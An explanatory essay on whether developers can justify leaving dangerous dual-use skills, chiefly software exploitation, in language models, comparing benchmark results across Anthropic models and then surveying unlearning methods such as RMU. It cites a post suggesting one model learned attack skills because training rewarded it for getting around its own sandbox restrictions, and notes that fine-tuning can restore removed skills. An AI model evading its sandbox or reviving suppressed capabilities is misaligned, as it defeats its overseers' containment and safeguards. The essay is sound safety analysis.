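# Whether AI developers can justify leaving a dangerous general capability in a model

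## How a dangerous skill can arise without being taught

Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a general-purpose large language model built for programming, research help and office work. It is also very good at attacking software, a skill Anthropic says it did not set out to teach. When making a model better at useful things also gives it a skill that could do serious harm, must the developer remove that skill, or can the company justify leaving it in?

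Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model, that the company "did not explicitly train" it to have these cybersecurity abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements make the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. The word "explicitly" leaves some doubt about how far the skill was a side effect, but the jump in performance was large.

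In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw to gain unauthorised control. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard. Mythos Preview found a sixteen-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service relies on. A video frame cut into 65,536 slices makes the program mistake a position that does not exist for a real one and write outside its allotted memory. This crashes the program, but Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to do anything worse with it. In FreeBSD, an operating system, the model found a seventeen-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit for it, with no human help after the first request. The exploit lets anyone on the internet take full control of a server running a common file-sharing service, without a login.

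Most of the improvement was in exploiting vulnerabilities. A month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partial control in 29 more attempts.

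Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the formal version of this test. The model received 50 groups of known crashes and had five tries at each, 250 in all. To succeed, it had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which JavaScript alone does not permit. The test setup lacked the browser's sandbox (the barrier that confines a hijacked page) and its other outer defences, so a success did not amount to breaking into a complete browser. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, but Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models when Anthropic removed them.

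A broader test used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that checks them for flaws. Anthropic ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to a complete hijack of the program's control flow at tier 5, which lets the attacker decide what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten targets, all of them fully patched.

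### How training produces a skill nobody asked for

A language model is a network of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, describes the main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer runs a huge amount of text and other data through the network, and an algorithm changes the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the training on smaller, chosen datasets to improve the model in some domain or shape how it responds. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the training procedure rewards the good ones and penalises the bad. People can judge the outputs, or, for mathematics and code, an automatic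 check can test things such as whether the answer is correct.

Nothing in that recipe has to involve attacking software. In a typical attempt with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container, essentially ask the model in one paragraph to find a security flaw, and leave it to work. The model reads the code and guesses where a flaw might be. It runs the program to check the guess, adds debugging code if useful, and writes up what it found. A programmer chasing an ordinary bug does much the same. Building the exploit takes more work, but Carlini and colleagues call that, too, "a mostly mechanical process" of chaining together known techniques. On this account, a model that becomes better at long programming jobs also becomes better at attacking software.

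### What counts as a capability

A capability is what a model can do when someone competently prompts or fine-tunes it, whether or not it normally agrees to do it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring skills between models, has a formal version. Take a model M, a range of questions Q, a range of ways of prompting P, and a metric m that scores the model's behaviour. The capability is present when the average score over questions q and prompts p reaches a threshold:

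E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

Here τ is a baseline, and the score must stay significantly above it even when someone slightly rewords the questions or prompts, so one lucky answer does not count. The same paper calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it.

Fine-tuning blurs the line between skills a model has and skills it could learn. With enough further training, almost any model could learn almost anything, so testers have to limit how much further training they allow for. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes testing what a model can do after about as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra computing as a motivated bad actor would put in. The paper acknowledges that there is no clear boundary and that the right amount of effort is an open question. The limit matters because,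 under this definition, a model still has a "removed" skill if an afternoon's fine-tuning brings it back.

Capability is easy to run together with three other things.

Knowing where a flaw is does not mean being able to exploit it. Opus 4.6 could hardly ever exploit the Firefox flaws that it had found itself.

Propensity is what a model tends to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A model that declines to write malware may still be able to write it. For this reason, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) separates the pre-mitigation model, which refuses no requests, from the version with safeguards. Anthropic used a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview, without safeguards, in some of its risk evaluations.

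Access is about who can use the model and on what terms. A developer can offer a model to the public through a chat window or limit it to a short list of approved partners, without changing the weights.

A dual-use capability has both beneficial and harmful uses. A byproduct capability is one the developer did not train for and that came with general improvement. "Byproduct" is close to the common term "emergent", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "emergent" only for capabilities that arise unexpectedly and are hard to predict, whereas a byproduct can be predictable. For example, Carlini and colleagues expect future models, their own and other companies', to keep improving at exploit development. If the next one does, the skill may again be a byproduct, even though they predicted it.

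### Bugs, viruses and persuasion

These definitions fit some skills better than others, and they fit bug-finding easily. It is more an ability to carry out a procedure than a store of facts, both defenders and attackers want it, and Anthropic says nobody trained for it directly. But "dual-use" covers a range of requests, which Anthropic sorts into three bands to monitor Mythos Preview: finding vulnerabilities, where harmless use is frequent; developing exploits, where there is some harmless use but attacks could do significant damage; and things like writing computer worms, where it expects harmless use to be very rare. Developing exploits can be defensive work. From the source code alone, the FreeBSD flaw might have seemed unexploitable, because a standard protection would normally stop that kind of attack. Anthropic's researchers learned only from the exploit the model built that the protection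 did not apply.

In virology, a dangerous skill is less clearly a byproduct of training. A developer chooses what goes into pre-training and includes virology papers along with the rest of biology, so the developer did train on the material, though without any thought of weapons. Much of the danger also lies in facts, which makes knowledge and capability harder to separate. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. This is an ordinary question in immunology, but answering it is also a step towards altering a virus so that the immune system misses it. A person refused help with that project could break it into a series of ordinary questions and ask them one at a time. Knowledge and capability are still not identical, since laboratory work also takes know-how that people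 seldom write down. Wybitul cites a 2025 study by Götting and colleagues which found that leading models have more of this tacit knowledge than 94% of expert virologists.

Persuasive writing is the hardest case to describe as a dangerous skill that arises without being taught. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines persuasion as influence through communication, including rational argument as well as emotional appeal. A charity's fundraising letter and a disinformation campaign may draw on the same skill. The worry in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is largely that AI could make political persuasion cheaper or better, and could hold targeted conversations with many people at once without tiring. Whether a text is harmful often depends on whether it is true, who is behind it and how many people receive it, none of which is a feature of the writing skill. It is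 also doubtful that this skill is a byproduct of training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the answers people prefer, and people presumably prefer convincing ones, so a developer may be training for persuasiveness without calling it that.

### Four responses

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its model, or expects one, can respond in four basic ways.

| Response | What the developer does | What it changes |
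|---|---|---|
| Remove | Leaves relevant material out of the training data, or updates the finished model to erase the skill | The weights: the model can no longer do the task |
| Train to refuse | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | The behaviour: the model can do the task but normally declines |
| Withhold | Keeps the model in-house, or releases it only to vetted users | The set of users |
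| Accept | Releases the model with the skill in place | Nothing |

Refusal training and removal both change a model's weights, but they differ in what a determined person could still get out of the model afterwards. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that refusal training leaves the underlying capability intact. The same is true of safety classifiers, which are separate detectors that read requests, outputs or the model's internal activity and block or reroute what they flag. A classifier changes how the product behaves without changing the model, so it belongs beside refusal in the table. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets a demanding standard for removal, under which restoring the skill should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it.

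*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) draws its main distinction between shaping capabilities, so that the model lacks the dangerous skill, and gating them, so that the skill exists but users cannot reach it. Removal is a form of shaping, while refusal training and withholding are forms of gating.

Developers combine these in practice. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners and monitored their use with classifiers. It went further with a later model, releasing it in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, with safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, describes the same arrangement. Both groups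 use the same underlying model, so the skill stays in the weights and the company controls who can use it.

### The argument for leaving the skill in

According to Roland and colleagues, a developer without such differentiated access must either deploy a model with dual-use capabilities and risk misuse, or withhold it and lose the benefits. The case for leaving the capability in place and addressing the danger another way rests on four premises.

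1. **The harmful skill cannot be separated cleanly from useful ones.** The technical name for this is entanglement, the degree to which a harmful skill rests on the same knowledge and procedures as useful skills, so that removing one damages the other. Carlini and colleagues' remark about patching and exploiting is a claim of this kind. So is the warning in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that curating training data may not work because dangerous knowledge is often dual-use as well.

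2. **Removal does not last, or it costs too much.** *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a capability that exists in a base model as "extremely hard to remove". According to Roland and colleagues, fine-tuning on a few examples can rapidly bring back a skill that developers erased after training. Leaving the material out beforehand holds up better, they write, but training a separate model for each group of users is prohibitively expensive at the largest scale.

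3. **Other measures reduce the harm enough.** Refusal training, safety classifiers and vetted access would have to stop enough of the dangerous use, including use by people who work hard at getting around them.

4. **The remaining harm is outweighed, or is not this developer's to answer for.** One version weighs the harm that gets through against the good the capability does. Another appeals to marginal risk, the harm that one developer's decision adds, given what is available from others anyway. A third holds that the blame falls on whoever misuses the model.

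The first two premises show only that removing the skill is a bad option. A developer could accept both and still not release the model, so justifying a release also requires the third and fourth. Either of the first two can be true without the other. A developer might remove a skill without harming the model's other abilities, but the skill might return after a little fine-tuning. That is a grave problem for a company that publishes its weights and a smaller one for a company that keeps them on its own servers. Or the skill might never return, but removing it might take away much of the model's programming ability.

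How much the fourth premise matters depends on the third. If safeguards stopped nearly all misuse, little harm would remain to weigh or to assign responsibility for. A developer also has to make the argument separately for each skill, because bug-finding, virology and persuasion differ in how they arise and in who can misuse them.

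## Whether the harmful skill can be separated from the useful ones

The first premise, that nobody can cleanly separate the harmful skill from the useful ones, covers several different claims. Carlini and colleagues write that the same improvements make Mythos Preview better at both patching and exploiting flaws. They could mean that the two tasks need the same facts, that they need the same procedures, or only that both scores rose in the same model. Shared facts or procedures would make the harmful skill hard to remove, but the scores might have risen together only because Anthropic worked on both tasks.

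### Three kinds of entanglement

Virology has the clearest cases of facts that useful and harmful skills share, such as which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise. To find out whether two skills share facts, a researcher would remove a set of facts from a model and then test it on useful and harmful questions. If both scores drop, the skills share those facts. If only the harmful score drops, only the harmful skill depends on them, and the developer can remove them with little loss of useful ability.

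Attacking software depends more on procedures shared with ordinary programming. A programmer with a crashing program traces backwards from the crash to the line of code that caused it. Someone building an exploit does the same, then works out what the crash lets them overwrite and how to use that to take control of the machine. These later steps include things most programmers never do, such as getting round defences that make a program's memory addresses unpredictable. The two skills therefore probably overlap heavily but not completely. Developers can test for this overlap by training a model only on ordinary programming and seeing whether its scores on attacks go up.

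Correlation across models is much weaker evidence that the skills can't be separated. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model gets a rough description of a known software flaw and has to reproduce it. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, reports scores of 73.1% for Opus 4.7, 78.8% for Opus 4.8 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic ranks the three models in the same order for general ability. That pattern would appear if programming and attacking were a single skill, but also if they had nothing in common and the company trained the higher-ranked models harder on both. The same problem arises in biology. Claude Opus 5 made significant gains over Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's automated tests of skills relevant to chemical and biological weapons, but the cause could be better reasoning or more biology in the training data. If the link is only a correlation, it should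 be possible to build a model in which one score changes and the other doesn't.

Even a strong result from the programming-only experiment would not establish the premise that removing the harmful skill damages the useful one. If training on programming alone produces a model that is good at attacks, then a developer cannot teach the useful skill without teaching some of the harmful one. But the developer might still be able to remove the parts specific to attacks afterwards and leave the rest intact. Testing whether removal does damage requires trying it, as researchers have done with small models.

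### A model without cyber training

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July 2026, comes close to the programming-only experiment. In its system card, Anthropic writes that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill at them probably comes from general improvement. In the launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic says more firmly that it "intentionally avoided" this training, as it had with Opus 4.8.

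Claude Mythos 5 is the natural comparison, since in June it was the strongest model at cyber tasks that Anthropic had tested. Anthropic ran all three models with their safeguards off. It had used the same Firefox test on Mythos Preview. The OSS-Fuzz test is a harder version of the earlier OSS-Fuzz test, with about 830 entry points for which testers already had an input that crashes the program.

Two newer tests also measure these skills in different ways. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, gives the model 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, along with the patch for each. It automatically checks how many of 16 capabilities on the way to full control the model demonstrates (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). CyScenarioBench, by the security company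 Irregular, tests whole operations on simulated networks with defensive monitoring and simulated employees. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

The last column of the table gives the share of the distance between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 covered:

share = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) ÷ (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
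| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Anthropic fairly describes Opus 5 as about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws and substantially worse at exploiting them. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 matters more for the first premise, because Anthropic says it avoided cyber training for both. Firefox exploits rose from 22 with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5, which was released two months later. On ExploitBench, where each model had 410 attempts, full exploits rose from 2 to 99. If Anthropic's description of the training is accurate, general improvement caused these increases, which is hard to explain unless exploiting software involves much of the same procedure as ordinary programming.

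How much this shows depends on what Anthropic counts as a cyber task. Finding memory errors in C code is part of many programming jobs, and the company does not say how it separated cyber tasks from ordinary programming. The training data also came partly from the public internet, which contains a lot of writing about security. Anthropic says it deduplicated and classified this data but does not mention removing security material. Opus 5 was therefore probably trained on a great deal of text about exploits, even though it was not deliberately trained to build them. Some of the data was also synthetic text generated by other models, and if any of those models were good at attacks, Opus 5 may have learned a little of the skill from their text.

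In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 caused a crash on 61.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets, but the table has 38.5%. In Opus 4.8's own card, 61.5% is the share of targets on which the model failed to score, so someone probably copied the failure rate as a success rate. The discrepancy makes little difference here, because Opus 5 would still have closed 97% of the gap from the higher starting point.

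A ceiling effect could matter more. Mythos Preview crashed 76.7% of the same targets, Opus 5 79.4% and Mythos 5 80.0%. If the remaining fifth of the targets are very hard, models of quite different ability would all score near 80%, and the 99% figure would overstate how close Opus 5 is to Mythos 5.

The line between finding flaws and exploiting them is also less clear than Anthropic's summary suggests. In the Firefox test, the model starts with crashes that Opus 4.6 had already discovered, so it doesn't have to find anything. A model gets half a mark for gaining control of a register, a small store of data inside the processor, which is an early stage of building an exploit. Opus 5 got at least that far in 87.2% of trials and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. This is a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at the early stages of exploitation, though Anthropic treats it as another sign that Opus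 5 is nearly as good at finding flaws. The difference between the two models is in completing exploits. The ExploitBench results are similar. When the test software prompted the models to keep going, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 of the 16 capabilities, against 10.80 for Mythos 5 and 5.56 for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 closed 87% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in partial progress and 75% of the gap in full exploits.

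### Equal at programming, and at attacking networks

Opus 5 appears to trail Mythos 5 by less in programming than in exploitation, which suggests that the two skills are at least partly distinct. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 beats every other model on Frontier-Bench, a software engineering test, and scores more than twice as high as Opus 4.8. On CursorBench, another coding test, it comes within 0.5% of the best score of Claude Fable 5, the public configuration of the model underlying Mythos 5.

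Fable 5 is an imperfect stand-in because its Frontier-Bench score may understate how well the underlying model programs. When a safety classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 or Opus 5, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic expects this to happen far more often with Fable 5. But ordinary coding tasks should not trigger many cybersecurity flags, and correcting the score by a few points would not mean that Opus 5 programs only half as well as Mythos 5. In these models, programming skill is therefore separate to some degree from the ability to carry out full exploits.

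The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got a different result on another kind of attack. It tested an early version of Opus 5 on three "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which the model has to link many smaller break-ins to reach a goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment. The institute concluded that Opus 5 "performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview". Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones", an office network, in eight of ten attempts, compared with six of ten for Mythos 5 in an earlier test. On "Doing Life", a similar network with antivirus software and other basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any previous model, though on average it completed fewer steps than the two Mythos models. On "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system, it completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview,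 the only model to have finished that range.

Ten attempts are too few to distinguish eight successes from six, and the ranges are small, undefended networks that the model can access from the start. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that leaving out cyber training yields a harmless model. The weaknesses planted in the ranges are common ones, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and an attacker who can use those does not need to write a new browser exploit. This kind of attack is much like system administration, so a model that is good at long technical jobs may learn to do it even if nobody trains it to.

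Opus 5's result on CyScenarioBench suggests the opposite, since that benchmark also tests long operations and the model closed only 41% of the gap. The difference might arise because Irregular's scenarios have monitoring that responds to the attacker and the institute's ranges don't. It might also be chance, since there are only nine challenges and three ranges.

### Why Opus 5 lags at exploits

The remaining gap may not be the effect of the missing training. If it is, Anthropic made the model weaker at the most dangerous step by leaving out the practice, and kept nearly all of the coding ability. The first premise would then be false for the part of the skill that matters most.

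Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity training that Opus 5 lacked. The Mythos 5 system card describes the training data in general terms and doesn't state, there or in the chapter on cybersecurity, whether the model trained on security tasks. Anthropic did say that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview, the nearest relative of Mythos 5, to have these skills. If the same is true of Mythos 5, then neither Mythos 5 nor Opus 5 had this training, and its omission cannot explain why they differ. One could reasonably suspect that Mythos 5 did have it, since Anthropic would hardly make a point of having "intentionally avoided" cyber training for two Opus models if it had avoided it for every model, but this suspicion rests on a choice of words.

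The models differ in other ways too. Anthropic sells Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, which suggests that Opus 5 is smaller, or at least cheaper to run. Anthropic also says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, despite the coding scores. A bigger model might be better at building complicated exploits for reasons unrelated to security practice. On ExploitGym, a public benchmark in which models try to turn 869 known vulnerabilities into working exploits, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours per task, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5* that it fell behind when they had six.

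A small general difference can also turn into a big one at the end of a long chain of steps. Suppose an exploit takes n steps, each of which the model gets right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a complete exploit is then

P(success) = pⁿ

If a full exploit took ten independent steps of equal difficulty, Opus 4.8's 8.8% success rate on Firefox would correspond to getting each step right 78% of the time. Opus 5's 52.4% would correspond to 94%, and Mythos 5's 88.4% to 99%. Opus 5 would then have closed about 75% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in per-step reliability, compared with 55% in overall success rate. Assuming twenty steps barely changes the 75% figure. Real exploits do not consist of steps like these, so the exact figures mean little. But the calculation shows how two models with the same cyber training could be nearly level at causing a crash,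 which takes few steps, and far apart at full exploits.

The cyber ranges suggest that slightly lower general reliability isn't the whole explanation. If Opus 5 were just a little less reliable at everything, it should have fallen well behind on long network attacks such as the 23-step "Doing Life", but it mostly kept up. Its weakness therefore seems specific to building exploits, as one would expect if practice mattered. The evidence is thin, though. A comparison that could settle the question would need two copies of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on security tasks.

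### The case that Anthropic trained the skill

Some people doubt that the skill was a byproduct. In April, a few days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) argued in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* that the jump in skill came mostly from reinforcement learning aimed directly at cyberattacks. He labels the post highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

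Millidge begins by arguing that attacking software is well suited to reinforcement learning, which needs a large supply of problems and an easy, reliable way to check answers. The internet is full of open-source programs to practise on, and checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one. Anthropic had also already built isolated environments in which its models practise programming, and it had been testing models for cyber skills as part of its safety work. Millidge suspects that the company turned those tests into training tasks.

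He also infers the cause from the pattern of scores. In his experience, making a model bigger produces broad, modest gains, whereas a spike in one skill usually means that someone built training tasks for it. Mythos Preview's gains were enormous in security, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. Ordinary programming skill still matters in this account. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes, so a model that never succeeds at an attack learns nothing from practising. A model that already programs well will sometimes succeed, and training can build on those successes.

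The size of the spike depends partly on the measure. Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview achieved full control on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while no other model they ran achieved it on any. But they also tested the models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and Mythos Preview's simulated thefts came to $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model's. That lead continued a trend among models since Opus 4.5, with the total doubling every 0.7 months. If a general improvement let a model complete the last few steps of an exploit, a count of finished exploits would show a spike, while a measure that gives partial credit would show a steady climb.

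Opus 5 is the best available test of Millidge's hypothesis, and its results are mixed. Without deliberate cyber training, it crashed more OSS-Fuzz targets than Mythos Preview and averaged slightly more ExploitBench capabilities (10.14 against 9.90, though it had more time per attempt, so the two scores are not strictly comparable). It did worse on finished exploits, with 4 OSS-Fuzz hijacks against 12 and a 52.4% success rate on Firefox against 70.8%. A model can therefore get most of the way to Mythos Preview's level without targeted training. This does not show how Mythos Preview itself got there, and the shortfall in finished exploits is roughly what Millidge's hypothesis predicts for a model that programs very well but has never practised exploitation.

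The LessWrong post *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes* takes a position between his account and Anthropic's. It argues with about 70% confidence that Mythos Preview picked up some of the skill through unplanned practice, because training sometimes rewarded it for getting around the restrictions of its own environments. One commenter replied that these environments are too narrow a set of targets to explain so broad a skill, and another that being a good programming agent is enough to explain being good at attacks. If the post is right, Anthropic's statement that it did not "explicitly" train the skill could be true and still leave out an important cause.

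Millidge's hypothesis, if correct, would change the first premise considerably. A developer that had built training tasks for exploits could not claim that the resulting skill was inseparable from programming, since it could have left those tasks out. Judging by Opus 5, the model would still learn to find flaws and attack networks without them, but much of its skill with exploits would result from the developer's choice. The developer might defend that choice on the grounds that defenders need working exploits to judge how serious a flaw is, but this is an argument about benefits and needs separate support.

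If the same hypothesis is right, the skill is also harder to keep out of a model in the long run. Millidge believes that current models have a lot of unused capacity, that this kind of training draws it out quickly, and that progress is limited by the work of building training tasks rather than by model size. He expected openly available models to reach similar levels within about a year if someone trained them this way. Since a capability includes what fine-tuning can bring out, a model like Opus 5 may already have most of what Mythos 5 has and lack only the practice. In that case, leaving out the training would reduce what ordinary users can get from the model but do much less to stop anyone able to train it further.

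### The attempt to hold the skill down in Opus 4.7

Leaving out practice is a mild intervention. Anthropic has also tried something that sounds closer to removing the skill. In April 2026, the week after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Opus 4.7. The launch post, *Claude Opus 4.7*, mentions in a parenthesis that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which presumably means lowering them by more than its other skills. The post doesn't describe the method or give any measurement of its effect.

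The scores are consistent with a successful attempt to separate the skills. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming on real projects, Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% against 53.4% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. Security scores hardly changed. According to the system card figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, both models scored 96% on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and Opus 4.7 scored 73% on CyberGym against 74% for Opus 4.6. The rate of full Firefox exploits rose from 0.8% to 1.2%, or from two to three in 250 trials. An eleven-point gain in coding with almost no change in attack scores suggests that the two skills are correlated rather than tightly entangled.

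The flat scores have more ordinary explanations, however. Cybench scores were already near the maximum, so they could not have risen much with or without the reduction. Both models produced full Firefox exploits so rarely that a decline would hardly have shown. Partial success on the Firefox test had more room to change, and it rose. Mowshowitz gives it as 45.2% for Opus 4.7 against 22.8% for Opus 4.6. In the later card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic puts Opus 4.7 at 35.2% for register control or better, which is still about one and a half times the Opus 4.6 figure. Whatever Anthropic did, the early stages of exploitation still improved along with coding.

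Comparing Opus 4.7 with the next model, Opus 4.8, does not help much either. Anthropic says it avoided cyber training for Opus 4.8. That model did better than Opus 4.7 on Firefox, where it produced full exploits in 8.8% of trials, and on ExploitBench, where it averaged 5.45 capabilities against 3.66. The two models scored about the same on OSS-Fuzz, where Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest grade on three targets and Opus 4.8 did not reach it on any. That result would be odd if Anthropic had strongly suppressed the skill in Opus 4.7.

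Testing whether Anthropic's effort to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skill worked would require the CyberGym score of a model trained the same way without that effort. A score of 80% would mean Anthropic had separated a good part of the skill from programming, while 73% would mean the effort had no effect. The public scores are compatible with either. Anthropic also has not disclosed whether the effort reduced the model's programming ability, or whether some further training would bring the cyber skill back.

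## Removing a skill from a finished model

Anthropic has not described how it tried to limit Opus 4.7's cyber skill, but other researchers have published many methods of unlearning, which update a finished model's weights to try to remove something it has learned. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), unlearning began as a way to protect privacy and copyright by undoing the influence of particular training data. For dangerous skills, the report's ideal is a model that stays unable to do the task even when people attack it to extract the knowledge, ask in a foreign language or fine-tune it a little.

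A developer starts by choosing two collections of data. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, such as papers on making pathogens more dangerous. The retain set contains what the model should keep, such as general biology or ordinary encyclopedia articles. The developer then adjusts the weights, written θ, to make this sum as small as possible:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + α · L_retain(θ)

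L_forget is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and L_retain is low when the model does as well as before on the retain set. A larger α better preserves the model's other abilities but erases less of the target skill. Unlearning methods differ mainly in how they define L_forget.

### Gradient ascent and RMU

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the model's prediction error, and gradient ascent moves them the opposite way on the forget set. L_forget is therefore the prediction error with a minus sign, and in the pure version α is zero. Prediction error has no upper limit, so training can always reduce the sum by making the model worse, and the damage spreads to everything else that relies on the same weights. Adding a retain term helps, but not always enough. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations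 of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that a model treated this way often struggled to write fluent text.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a less destructive method and a test for it. The test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or a step towards it, so that publishing them doesn't reveal anything dangerous. A model with a low score probably lacks the facts needed to help with a weapon, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can combine those facts.

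The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on the model's internal activity. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU picks one fairly early layer and uses these two terms:

L_forget = average over hazardous tokens t of ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

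L_retain = average over harmless tokens t of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

M(t) is the edited model's activations for token t at the chosen layer, and M₀(t) is the original model's. The vector u is a fixed random direction, and the number c makes it large. Training pushes the activations on hazardous text towards large numbers that the later layers cannot use, while keeping the activations on harmless text where they were. RMU changes the weights of only three layers, so anything stored in the later layers remains.

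This looked like a success in Li and colleagues' tests. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, though it fell much more in neighbouring subjects such as virology. An automated search for prompts that break a model's defences succeeded in under 50 steps against the original version of a larger model, Yi-34B, but still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps against the RMU version.

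However, fine-tuning on cybersecurity texts restored the cybersecurity score, according to the appendix, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. Later refinements include *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (2025), which aims to scramble activations more selectively where hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap.

### Whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden

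A model may score low on a test like WMDP because the knowledge is gone from its weights, because the knowledge is still there but ordinary prompts don't elicit it, or because the model is declining to answer.

On a multiple-choice test, a model that refuses to answer can look like one that has lost the knowledge. Testers usually ignore what the model writes and check which of the four answer letters it rates most probable, which should reveal an answer the model knows but refuses to give. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained a copy of Zephyr-7B to refuse hazardous questions, without trying to erase anything. Its score on the biology questions still fell from 64.4% to 27.9%, slightly below the RMU version's 29.9%. The two models differed only when the researchers read answers from their intermediate layers, where the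 refusing model got about half the questions right and the RMU model stayed near chance.

By reading the intermediate layers, a tester can therefore distinguish a model that declines to answer from one whose activations are scrambled. The tester cannot confirm this way that the knowledge is gone, because scrambling can also hide it from this test. That requires training the model a little more and checking whether the knowledge returns.

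Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of "gone". The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and a developer had trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning really removes the fact, the finished weights should give no clue to which world the model came from. In symbols:

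I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

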